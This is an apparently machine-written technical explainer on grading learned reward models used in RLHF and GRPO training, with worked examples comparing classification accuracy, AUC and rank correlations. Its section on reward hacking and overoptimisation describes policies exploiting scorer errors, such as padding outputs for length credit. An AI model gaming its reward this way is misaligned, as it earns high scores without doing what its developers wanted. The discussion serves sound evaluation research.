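# Rank correlation and classification accuracy as tests of a learned reward

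## How a learned score becomes a reward, and how scorers are graded

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its outputs a numerical reward and adjusting the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. In chess, the rules determine the reward, but no rule does so for a helpful answer or a neatly folded shirt, so developers train a second model, called a scorer, to take an output and return a number. Depending on the setting, the literature calls a scorer a reward model, a judge or a verifier.

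The model being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over all possible outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$. The reference reward is the quality that the developers want the outputs to have. Often this is human judgement, which nobody can collect for every output of a training run, so developers use the scorer instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for training chat models, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a scorer to those comparisons and then train the policy to produce outputs that score highly.

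A policy learns its scorer's mistakes, so developers want to test the scorer before training on it. The decisive test would be to train a policy and look at the result, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this prohibitively expensive in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Developers usually compare the scorer with the reference reward on a stored set of outputs instead. Classification accuracy measures how often the scorer puts a single output on the right side of a line between good and bad, while rank correlation measures how well it orders outputs. It is possible that neither captures the property that matters. Choosing a statistic sensibly requires knowing how training uses the scores.

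### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a convenient example because its formula is short and many current systems use it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it along with a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One step works as follows.

1. The training program takes a batch of prompts and freezes a copy of the current policy.
2. For each prompt, the frozen copy draws a group of $G$ outputs (64 in the DeepSeekMath run).
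3. The scorer rates them, which yields scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
4. The program converts each score into a group-normalised advantage, $A_i = \dfrac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$.
5. An update to the policy's parameters makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable.

When the scorer rates only finished outputs, every token (word or piece of a word) in an output has the same advantage. The update also includes two mechanisms that discourage large changes to the policy. Clipping removes any extra gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction away from the frozen copy's in the direction the advantage favours. The second mechanism is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and an earlier reference version of it, which measures how much their probability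 distributions differ.

All the arithmetic that follows uses an invented example with five outputs to one prompt. The reference reward runs from 0 to 10, and an output counts as good if its reward is at least 5.

| Output | Reference reward | Class | Score | Rank by reference | Rank by score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | good | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | +0.88 |
| B | 7 | good | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | +1.32 |
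| C | 6 | good | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | −0.88 |
| D | 2 | bad | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 1 | bad | 0.3 | 5 | 5 | −1.32 |

The mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.23. D would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the advantage formula doesn't use a threshold. D's score equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero and doesn't raise or lower its probability. If the other four outputs had scored lower, the same 0.6 would have given D a positive advantage. Subtracting 0.5 from all five scores would put every output below the threshold but leave the advantages unchanged. Doubling all the scores would also leave the advantages unchanged.

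The formula is also used well outside mathematics. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) applies it to reasoning about video and describes it as encouraging responses whose rewards are above the group average. *Dr. MAS* (2026) applies it to teams of language models that work on one task, and gives every agent that contributed to a run the same advantage. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) keeps the formula but replaces the learned scorer with checks that a program can verify. *C-GRPO* (2026) has groups of varying size, so it subtracts the group mean from each output's reward and then normalises over the whole batch. In all four, an output's advantage depends on how the other outputs for the same prompt scored.

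### The objective behind the step

One might suspect that the comparison is a quirk of GRPO. It goes deeper than that. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the general objective of RLHF as

$$\phi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big),$$

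where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $r$ for the scorer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\lambda\ge 0$ for the weight of the KL penalty. In words: raise the average score of what the policy produces, without drifting too far from where it began. Policy-gradient methods climb this objective by following its slope. For the reward term the slope is

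$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big),$$

an estimator known as REINFORCE, which *C-GRPO* credits to Williams (1992). Each output pulls its own log-probability upward in proportion to its reward.

Each response's reward scales its own term in the gradient, but only the differences between rewards for the same prompt affect the expected gradient. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$. Subtracting any constant $b$ from all the rewards for a prompt therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

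The simplest case shows this exactly. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible output, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Razin and colleagues use this "tabular" policy for part of their theory. The slope with respect to the logit of output $y$ then works out, for a single prompt and leaving the KL penalty aside, as

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big),$$

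where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward that the policy currently gets on that prompt. A logit rises when its output scores above the policy's own present average and falls when it scores below. The bar is therefore a moving one. As the policy improves the average climbs, and an output that training reinforced early in the run may count against itself later. GRPO's group mean is an estimate of this average from $G$ samples. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets its baseline from an additional learned model, typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* presents the saving of that model as GRPO's main attraction.

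### Best-of-n

A scorer can also steer outputs without any training. In best-of-n, the policy draws $n$ outputs to a prompt and the scorer's favourite is kept:

$$y^\ast=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y).$$

In the example, best-of-five returns B, whose reference reward is 7, instead of A, whose reference reward is 9. Best-of-two keeps the higher-scoring output of a pair. Over the ten possible pairs, it yields an average reference reward of 6.5, compared with 5.0 for a random pick and 7.1 for a flawless scorer. The share of pairs in which best-of-two keeps the better output equals the share that the scorer orders correctly.

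Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves that order, such as squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms, leaves the choice unchanged. The group-normalised advantage stays the same only if the scores are shifted or rescaled. Neither calculation uses a threshold.

Frick and colleagues test scorers using best-of-n selection. They draw 32 responses per prompt from one language model, on tasks where a program can check the answer, and plot how often the highest-scored response is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. They summarize the curve by its highest point, its value at 32, and its squared distance from what a perfect scorer would achieve.

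### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Those curves sometimes fall. On MBPP-Plus, a coding benchmark, Frick and colleagues found that many scorers picked worse responses when given more candidates. They explain that a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain one that exploits the scorer.

Reward hacking means earning a high score through the scorer's errors instead of doing what was wanted. For example, if a scorer gives a little extra credit for length, a policy in training will move towards padding. Overoptimisation is the stage of a training run (or the region of a best-of-n curve) where the score still rises while the reference reward stalls or falls. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trace overoptimisation to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes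 a target. Reward hacking is one cause of overoptimisation, but noise in the scores can be enough, since picking the highest score also favours outputs whose scores are too high by chance.

The KL penalty exists partly to delay overoptimisation, and *DeepSeekMath* describes it as the standard way to limit the problem. The paper also tries a version of the procedure that keeps retraining the scorer on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, because an old scorer may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed.

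### The measures

Each measure below compares the scorer with the reference reward on stored outputs, and the five outputs in the table supply the numbers.

Classification accuracy is the share of single outputs that the scorer puts on the right side of a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the scorer gets A, B and E right but wrongly rejects C and wrongly accepts D, so its accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the scorer accepts, which here is one of two, or 50%.

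Both figures depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) removes this dependence by taking every threshold into account. To compute it, one lowers the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, plots the share of good outputs accepted (vertical) against the share of bad outputs accepted (horizontal) at each position, and takes the area under the curve. In the example, the curve rises to 2/3 as B and A are accepted, moves right by 1/2 at D, rises to 1 at C, and moves right by another 1/2 at E. The area is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

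Counting pairs gives the same number. Three good and two bad outputs form six good–bad pairs, and the scorer orders five of them correctly, missing only C against D. The two methods agree because each step to the right belongs to one bad output, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of good outputs that score above it. Adding up the steps therefore gives the share of good–bad pairs in the right order. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie conventionally counting half, which makes it pairwise accuracy restricted to good–bad pairs. It measures order, though Frick and colleagues, like many textbooks, present it as a measure of a scorer's strength as a classifier.

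Pairwise accuracy drops the restriction. It is the share of all output pairs that the scorer puts in the same order as the reference reward, or in Razin and colleagues' notation the expected value of

$$\mathbb{1}\big(\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big),$$

where $r_G$ is the reference reward and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Of the ten pairs in the example the scorer reverses two, A–B and C–D, so pairwise accuracy is 80%.

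Kendall correlation rests on the same count. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed it as a coefficient for two rankings of the same objects, and commended it as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. It is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. One can also read it off the number of swaps between neighbours that would turn one ranking into the other, which is two here. With $N$ for the number of correctly ordered pairs among $n$ outputs, the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* comes to

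$$\tau=\frac{2\big(2N-\tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}\big)}{n(n-1)}=2P-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{\tau+1}{2},$$

where $P=N\big/\tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}$ is pairwise accuracy. The example agrees: (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. The identity needs data without ties, because a tied pair is neither correctly nor wrongly ordered.

Pearson correlation measures how closely raw values follow a straight line. Hauke and Kossowski (2011), in *Comparison of Values of Pearson's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients*, trace the idea to Auguste Bravais in 1846 and the standard method of calculation to Karl Pearson in 1896. To calculate the coefficient, one multiplies each output's deviation from the mean reference reward by its deviation from the mean score, then adds up the products. Dividing this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations gives the coefficient, which here is 2.4/√(46 × 0.26), or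 about 0.69.

The psychologist Charles Spearman adapted Pearson's coefficient in 1904 for quantities that one can put in order but cannot measure on a scale. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which is how MathWorld defines it. Without ties it reduces to the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation*,

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

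where $d_i$ is the difference between an output's two ranks. The differences in the example are −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0, their squares sum to 4, and $r_s$ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With ties, one gives the tied outputs their average rank and uses Pearson's formula on the ranks.

Spearman was 0.8 and Kendall 0.6 on the same data, and Spearman is usually the larger of the two. If two quantities are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the large-sample formulas in the two encyclopedia articles give a Spearman near 0.48 and a Kendall near 0.33. A reader who compares one paper's Kendall with another's Spearman may therefore mistake a difference between formulas for a difference between scorers.

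A scorer's rank correlation also depends on which outputs are ranked together. Within-prompt correlation is the rank correlation among several outputs to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Pooled correlation ranks all outputs in one list, so it can be high merely because the scorer rates outputs to easy prompts above outputs to hard ones, a comparison not used when training on groups.

A scorer is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 70% of the outputs it rates at 0.7 are good. In the example, the average score is 0.6 and three of the five outputs are good, so the scorer is calibrated on average. The Brier score is a stricter check. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for good, 0 for bad), so 0 is perfect. Here it is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09)/5 = 0.172. It penalizes both ordering errors and misplaced confidence.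 Frick and colleagues include it in their benchmark as one of three measures meant to expose uncertainty and over-confidence.

### Two meanings of "accuracy"

In papers on reward models, "accuracy" nearly always means pairwise accuracy, rather than classification accuracy as in most of machine learning. Wen and colleagues measure it on preference data, where each item is a pair with a chosen and a rejected response. Razin and colleagues define it by the sign formula above. RewardBench, the benchmark that Wen and colleagues use, has 5,970 responses to 2,985 prompts, two for each. Random guessing scores 50% on both pairs and a balanced set of single outputs, so readers can't tell from the score alone which kind of accuracy a paper has reported.

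Both papers question whether accuracy is enough to identify a good scorer, but the statistic they call accuracy is already a ranking measure. A reader who takes the word in its ordinary sense could mistake their criticism for evidence that classification is the wrong test and ranking the right one. With two outputs per prompt and no ties, this accuracy is equivalent to within-prompt rank correlation, so any weakness found in one applies to the other. Spearman and Kendall coincide for $n=2$, and each prompt contributes +1 or −1, so an accuracy of $P$ gives an average correlation of $2P-1$. For example, an accuracy of 80% is a within-prompt correlation of 0.6.

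"Correlation" also refers to different things in different papers. Frick and colleagues report Spearman and Kendall correlations for a ranking of 20 language models, which a scorer orders by how often it favours their answers. Wen and colleagues compute a Spearman correlation between the accuracy of a set of scorers and the success of the policies trained on them. Neither correlation measures how well a scorer ranks several outputs for the same prompt.

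### The case for ranking measures

The argument for grading a scorer by how well it orders outputs is that the training update compares outputs to the same prompt, as does best-of-n selection. Neither depends on where the threshold between good and bad falls on the scorer's scale, so a test that depends on that threshold measures something neither uses.

A scorer fitted to human comparisons may have no meaningful threshold between good and bad outputs. The usual loss for a pair with preferred output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$ is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scored output. Because the loss depends only on this gap, adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another would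 leave it unchanged. Wen and colleagues add a regularisation term on the squared scores, which fixes their general level but does not place zero at the boundary between good and bad. Computing classification accuracy for such a scorer therefore requires choosing a threshold that its training did not supply. *DeepSeekMath* notes that advantages computed relative to a group suit scorers trained on comparisons.

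Using a threshold to label outputs good or bad also discards the order within each class, so the labels rank only good–bad pairs, those with one good and one bad output. A group of 64 outputs has 2,016 pairs. If half the outputs are good, 1,024 of the pairs are good–bad, about 51%. Once the policy has improved to the point where 60 of the 64 are good, only 240 are, about 12%. Classification accuracy cannot grade the order of the other 88%, and almost all of those pairs are between good outputs, which is where further improvement has to come from. AUC has the same limitation because it also counts only good–bad pairs. If the reference reward itself only distinguishes right from wrong, there is no order within the classes to lose.

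Thresholding the reward makes the update worse in the small example. If scores above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, A, B and D all get an advantage of +0.82. The update then reinforces D, a bad output that it left alone under the raw scores, as strongly as the best answer in the group. If all five outputs had passed the threshold, every deviation from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

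The argument fails for training methods that apply a threshold. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* compares with GRPO, the developers discard outputs with wrong answers and train on the rest. If a learned scorer does that filtering, classification accuracy at the chosen cut-off is close to the right test. The false-positive rate is closer still, because every bad output that gets through becomes training data. The same applies to a verifier that returns only pass or fail. For a graded score used in a policy gradient or best-of-n, it is better to test order, although the group-normalised advantage also depends on the distances between scores, which rank measures don't capture.

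## Worked cases in which the measures disagree

Suppose a policy produces six outputs with reference rewards 1 through 6, and an output counts as good if its reward is at least 4. Two scorers rate the outputs, and a score above 0.5 counts as a pass.

| Reference reward | Class | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | bad | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | bad | 0.1 | 0.15 |
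| 4 | good | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 5 | good | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 6 | good | 0.7 | 0.30 |

Scorer A puts every output on the right side of the threshold, so its classification accuracy is 100%. Its AUC is 1 because all nine good–bad pairs are in the right order. But the order within each class is reversed. A's ranks, with 1 as the lowest score, are 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4. The squared differences from the true ranks sum to 16, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. Six of the fifteen pairs are reversed, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Best-of-six returns the output with reward 4, the worst of the good outputs.

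Scorer B orders all six correctly, so Spearman, Kendall and AUC are all 1. It also rejects everything, and its classification accuracy is 50%.

Scorer A gets 0.54 on Spearman but 0.2 on Kendall because the two formulas weight mistakes differently. *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (2018) notes that Spearman resembles Kendall with an additional weight for how far apart the swapped items are. The fifteen pairs here have a total gap of 35 ranks, the six reversed pairs account for 8 of those, and 1 − 2 × 8/35 is again 0.54. With evenly spaced rewards, this is also the share of the possible gain that A delivers in best-of-two selection. A's picks have an average reward of 4.13, compared with 3.5 for a random pick and 4.67 for a flawless scorer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls this share recovery. For best-of-six, A's recovery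 is 20%.

A would still do some good in a GRPO step on all six outputs. The outputs with rewards 4, 5 and 6 get advantages of +1.29, +0.96 and +0.64, and all three bad outputs get negative ones. But once the policy has stopped producing bad outputs, the advantages in a group made up of 4, 5 and 6 are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training moves the policy towards the worst of the three.

B's fault is much easier to repair. Moving the threshold to 0.175 raises its classification accuracy to 100%, and a handful of labelled outputs would be enough to find that threshold. No order-preserving correction can repair A. Landesberg fitted order-preserving corrections to five language models used as judges. The judges' correlation with the reference labels rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

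### When the score is a gate

When the score decides whether an answer goes to a user or a human reviewer, the right test is classification accuracy at the threshold in use, as it is for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A is the better scorer for this use, and B fails the test until someone changes the threshold.

Classification accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. If 1% of outputs are bad, a scorer that accepts everything is 99% accurate, so a developer also needs the share of bad outputs the scorer accepts (the false-positive rate) and the share of good outputs it rejects.

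The threshold also has to hold on new data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human helpfulness ratings. For five of six reward models, the same threshold kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2, a related collection. Some of the increase may reflect real differences between the collections, whose responses and raters come from different sources. Even so, a threshold's accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

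### One list, or one list per prompt

The same six numbers could also come from two prompts, with rewards 1, 2 and 3 for outputs answering a hard prompt and 4, 5 and 6 for outputs answering an easy one. The pooled Spearman correlation for scorer A is still 0.54, but scorer A reverses the order within each prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is −1.

A's scores can only distinguish an easy prompt from a hard one. Group-normalised training on these scores reinforces the worst answer to each prompt. For the hard prompt, the scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the worst answer gets the largest advantage. Best-of-three also selects the worst answers, with rewards of 1 and 4. Their average is 2.5, compared with 3.5 for picking at random.

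Adding prompts makes the pooled figure look better. With $k$ prompts of three outputs each, every group reversed and no overlap in quality between prompts, the pooled correlation is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\cdot 8k}{3k(9k^2-1)}=1-\frac{16}{9k^2-1}.$$

For ten prompts this is 0.98, and the within-prompt correlation is still −1.

Machine translation researchers have dealt with this problem for years, because they too score several outputs for the same input. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, call the pooled correlation "no-grouping" and the within-prompt one "group-by-item", where an item is a source sentence. The field's annual shared task has used both. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, show how much the two can differ with a scorer whose only input is the source sentence. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot help anyone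 choose between them. On English–German data, its pooled Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.262, higher than the 0.149 for BLEU, a long-established measure that does use the translation, but its group-by-item correlation was 0.

Real judges of chatbot answers show a milder version of this disagreement. Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four responses from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 100. The pooled correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. About three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's scores, and four fifths of that in the labels, came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing the best of four responses to the same prompt. Recovery was 21%, and GPT-5 gave the highest score to the best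 response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. In a smaller follow-up, the pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. The reference labels are a proxy for quality, and Landesberg tested only selection, not training.

Grouping by prompt doesn't protect against a test set that is too easy. When Landesberg added comparisons with a deliberately unhelpful response, the same judge's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although its ability to separate similar responses had not changed. The test outputs therefore need to be about as close in quality as the ones the scorer will have to separate in use.

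Averaging over prompts also has statistical drawbacks. With three outputs and no ties, Spearman can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so a single prompt provides very little information. Each prompt also counts equally, no matter how much its outputs differ. As a compromise, DiIanni and Deutsch propose pooling the score differences between translations of the same sentence across all sentences, then computing one Pearson correlation on them. Large differences then count for more, and translations of different sentences are not compared. However, this correlation is sensitive to outliers, and in their noise tests one extreme score could distort it.

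Pooled comparison is the right choice when the decision requires comparing responses to different prompts. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best 30% of a large collection of responses as training data. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt is harmless in best-of-n and GRPO, but here it moves that prompt's responses up or down the ranking of the whole collection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by subtracting from each score the reward model's average score for separate responses to the same prompt. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

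They also trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without it had slightly higher within-prompt pairwise accuracy (0.761 against 0.753) but selected responses with ratings 0.118 points lower. Selecting higher-rated data may not produce a better model, since a preliminary comparison found no difference between models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the subtraction.

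### One mistake at the top

Take $n$ outputs in perfect order, except that the worst one has the highest score. Its rank is off by $n-1$, and each of the other $n-1$ outputs moves down one place. The squared differences sum to $(n-1)^2+(n-1)=n(n-1)$, so

$$r_s=1-\frac{6n(n-1)}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6}{n+1}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ the correlation is 0.994. Best-of-1,000 over the whole set nevertheless returns the worst output.

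A single misplaced output in a thousand is enough to produce a complete overoptimisation curve as the sample grows. Suppose the rewards run from 1 to 1,000 and outputs are drawn at random without replacement. The average reward of the highest-scored output is 500.5 with one draw, climbs to about 940 at 31 draws, and then declines because larger samples contain the misplaced output more often. At 500 draws it is back to 500, no better than a random pick.

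Moving the best output to the bottom instead would give the same Spearman correlation of 0.994. Best-of-1,000 would then return the second-best output, a loss of one point. Spearman and Kendall treat the two ends of the list alike, but best-of-n does not.

Several measures give more weight to the top. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from search engines, where users mostly look at the first few results. Each output contributes a gain $g_i$, larger for better outputs, which shrinks with its position in the scorer's list:

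$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_i g_i/\log_2(1+s_i)}{\sum_i g_i/\log_2(1+t_i)},$$

where $s_i$ is the output's position by score and $t_i$ its position by reference reward, both counted from the top. A perfect order gives 1. Wen and colleagues adapt it to reward models by basing the gain on the reference rank. They also use mean reciprocal rank, which looks up the reference rank of the highest-scored output, takes one divided by that rank, and averages over prompts.

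In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use top-10% agreement, the overlap between the 10% of outputs the scorer rates highest and the 10% the reference reward rates highest. They argue that hacking happens among high-scoring outputs, where a correlation over the whole range can miss disagreements.

The next table applies most of these measures to the cases so far. For NDCG, an output's gain is the number of outputs that score lower than it under the reference reward. For the set of 1,000, the better half counts as good, and the threshold classifies every output correctly except the misplaced one.

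| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B | Worst of 1,000 on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 100% | 50% | 99.9% |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Spearman | 0.54 | 1 | 0.994 |
| Kendall | 0.2 | 1 | 0.996 |
| NDCG | 0.89 | 1 | 0.987 |
| Reciprocal rank of the top pick | 0.33 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Recovery, best of the whole set | 20% | 100% | −100% |

The misplaced output barely changes NDCG, and top-10% agreement would be 99%. Measures differ in how heavily they weight the top ranks, and one that averages over a hundred outputs can still hide an error in the single output that best-of-n picks. Only reciprocal rank and recovery reveal the error, because they depend only on the pick, which also makes them noisy, so they need many prompts. Top-10% agreement may also add little in practice. When Beigi and colleagues compared reconstructed rewards with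 five known reward models, agreement ranged from 88.9% to 93.2% and ranked the five in exactly the same order as Spearman correlation did.

### Yes/no labels and rare positives

The reference reward is often a binary label, such as whether a program passes its tests. A continuous scorer gives every output a different rank, but the labels supply only two ranks, so the Spearman correlation cannot reach 1 even if every positive scores above every negative.

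To find the ceiling, let $p$ be the share of positives and $U$ the rank of an output's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a large set without tied scores, $U$ is uniform, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. Let $Y$ be 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Tied labels take their average rank, and since there are only two values, correlating with those ranks is the same as correlating with $Y$ itself, whose variance is $p(1-p)$. A perfect scorer places the positives in the top share $p$ of the list, so their mean rank is $1-p/2$, and

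$$\operatorname{Cov}(U,Y)=p\Big(1-\frac p2\Big)-\frac p2=\frac{p(1-p)}2,$$

$$r_s=\frac{p(1-p)/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/12}}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the highest possible rank correlation is 0.87. It falls to 0.52 when 10% of examples are positive and to 0.17 when 1% are.

The same steps work for an imperfect scorer. The mean rank of the positives exceeds that of the negatives by AUC − ½, which gives

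$$r_s=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,\,(2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1).$$

With yes/no labels, Spearman is a rescaled AUC multiplied by a factor that depends only on the share of positives. The two measures therefore rank scorers in the same order on the same pooled data. But Spearman values are not comparable between datasets with different shares of positives. A perfect scorer on data with 1% positives and a poor scorer with an AUC of 0.6 on data with 50% positives both get a Spearman of 0.17. AUC is better for such comparisons because it does not depend on the share of positives.

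The ceiling on Spearman's correlation also depends on how the software treats ties. If it breaks tied labels at random instead of averaging their ranks, the maximum is $3p(1-p)$, or 0.75 for balanced labels and 0.03 for 1% positives. *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) derives a limit for the original form of Kendall's correlation, which divides by all pairs. When one variable is binary and the other continuous, it cannot exceed about $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5.

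AUC can mislead when positives are rare and only the top of the list matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are positive, and 99 of the 9,900 negatives score above every positive while the rest score below every positive. The scorer ranks 99% of positive–negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.99. But only one of the 100 highest-scored outputs is positive, so precision at 100 (the share of positives among the top 100) is 1%, the same as expected from random picks. Precision at 100 is the number to report if somebody will use the top 100. If the cut-off is not yet fixed, one can average the precision at each point where a positive appears in the list, which approximates the area under the precision–recall curve. This average is about 0.31 here, compared with 1 for a perfect scorer.

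### Ties and coarse scores

Ties in the scores cause different problems from ties in the labels. Suppose a judge rates the six outputs from the first case on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings, from the worst output to the best, are 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5. It orders eight of the fifteen pairs correctly and ties the other seven. Pairwise accuracy is 53% if a tie counts as wrong, 77% if it counts as half and 100% if it counts as right. Spearman correlation with average ranks is 0.83. Best-of-six has to pick at random among the four outputs rated 5, so the expected reward is 4.5 and recovery is 40%. In a GRPO step, the bad output with reward 3 gets the same advantage as the best output, +0.71.

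Language models often produce ratings like these. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale, but the scores of two Qwen3 models clustered near 10. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) measured how often model ratings agreed with human-style preference labels from GPT-4. Strict agreement required the preferred response to score higher, while lenient agreement also accepted a tie. Lenient agreement reached 92.6%, far above the strict figures.

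A finer scale does not necessarily prevent ties. Landesberg allowed scores from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, which left 66.5% of the pairs tied. GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs without ties, but on only 55.2% when ties counted as half, close to the 50% expected by chance. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which of two responses was better, instead of scoring each one separately, cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised best-of-two recovery from 21% to 61%. But separate scores did better in a stricter best-of-four test that compared every pair.

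Whether a scorer should get credit for predicting a tie depends on the use. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with reference scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One scorer returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, and a second returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Kendall's τ-b, the usual tie-corrected version, is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer a pairwise accuracy that counts correctly predicted ties, which is 93% for the first scorer and 60% for the second. This measure suits the evaluation of translations, because many are equally free of errors. For best-of-six it favours the wrong scorer, since the second scorer picks the best output and the first picks the second-best. It is less clear which scorer is better for training on group-normalised advantages, because the second also gives different scores to four equally bad outputs, and the policy would learn from those differences.

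Ties can remove prompts from the test. If a scorer gives every output for a prompt the same score, the rank correlation for that prompt is undefined, and evaluators commonly leave it out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of a strong translation metric into a few broad buckets and found that its average correlation rose substantially, because the difficult sentences had become ties and dropped out. Reports of within-prompt correlation should therefore state how many prompts were included. Counting undefined correlations as zero keeps those prompts in the average, but it also penalises a scorer for tying outputs that are equally good.

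## What theory says about order, spacing and lost reward

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any $n$, no scorer yields a higher expected reference reward than one that orders every output correctly. The proof is that such a scorer always gives the highest score to the best of the candidates the policy draws.

Order can also be enough for training. Suppose every output earns a fixed reward, the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt freely, and there is no penalty for changing the policy. The policy with the highest average score then always produces the top-scored output, so two scorers that rank outputs in the same order have the same optimal policy. Most training runs don't meet all of these conditions, and then spacing matters too.

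### Same order, different best policy

Suppose policy P always earns a reward of 5, while policy Q earns 0 or 9 with equal chance. P is better, with an average of 5 against 4.5. If the reward is squared, P averages 25 and Q averages 40.5, so Q scores higher. Squaring keeps 0, 5 and 9 in order, so the Spearman correlation between the original and squared rewards is 1. A scorer that returned the squared reward would therefore pass every test of order but still steer training towards the worse policy.

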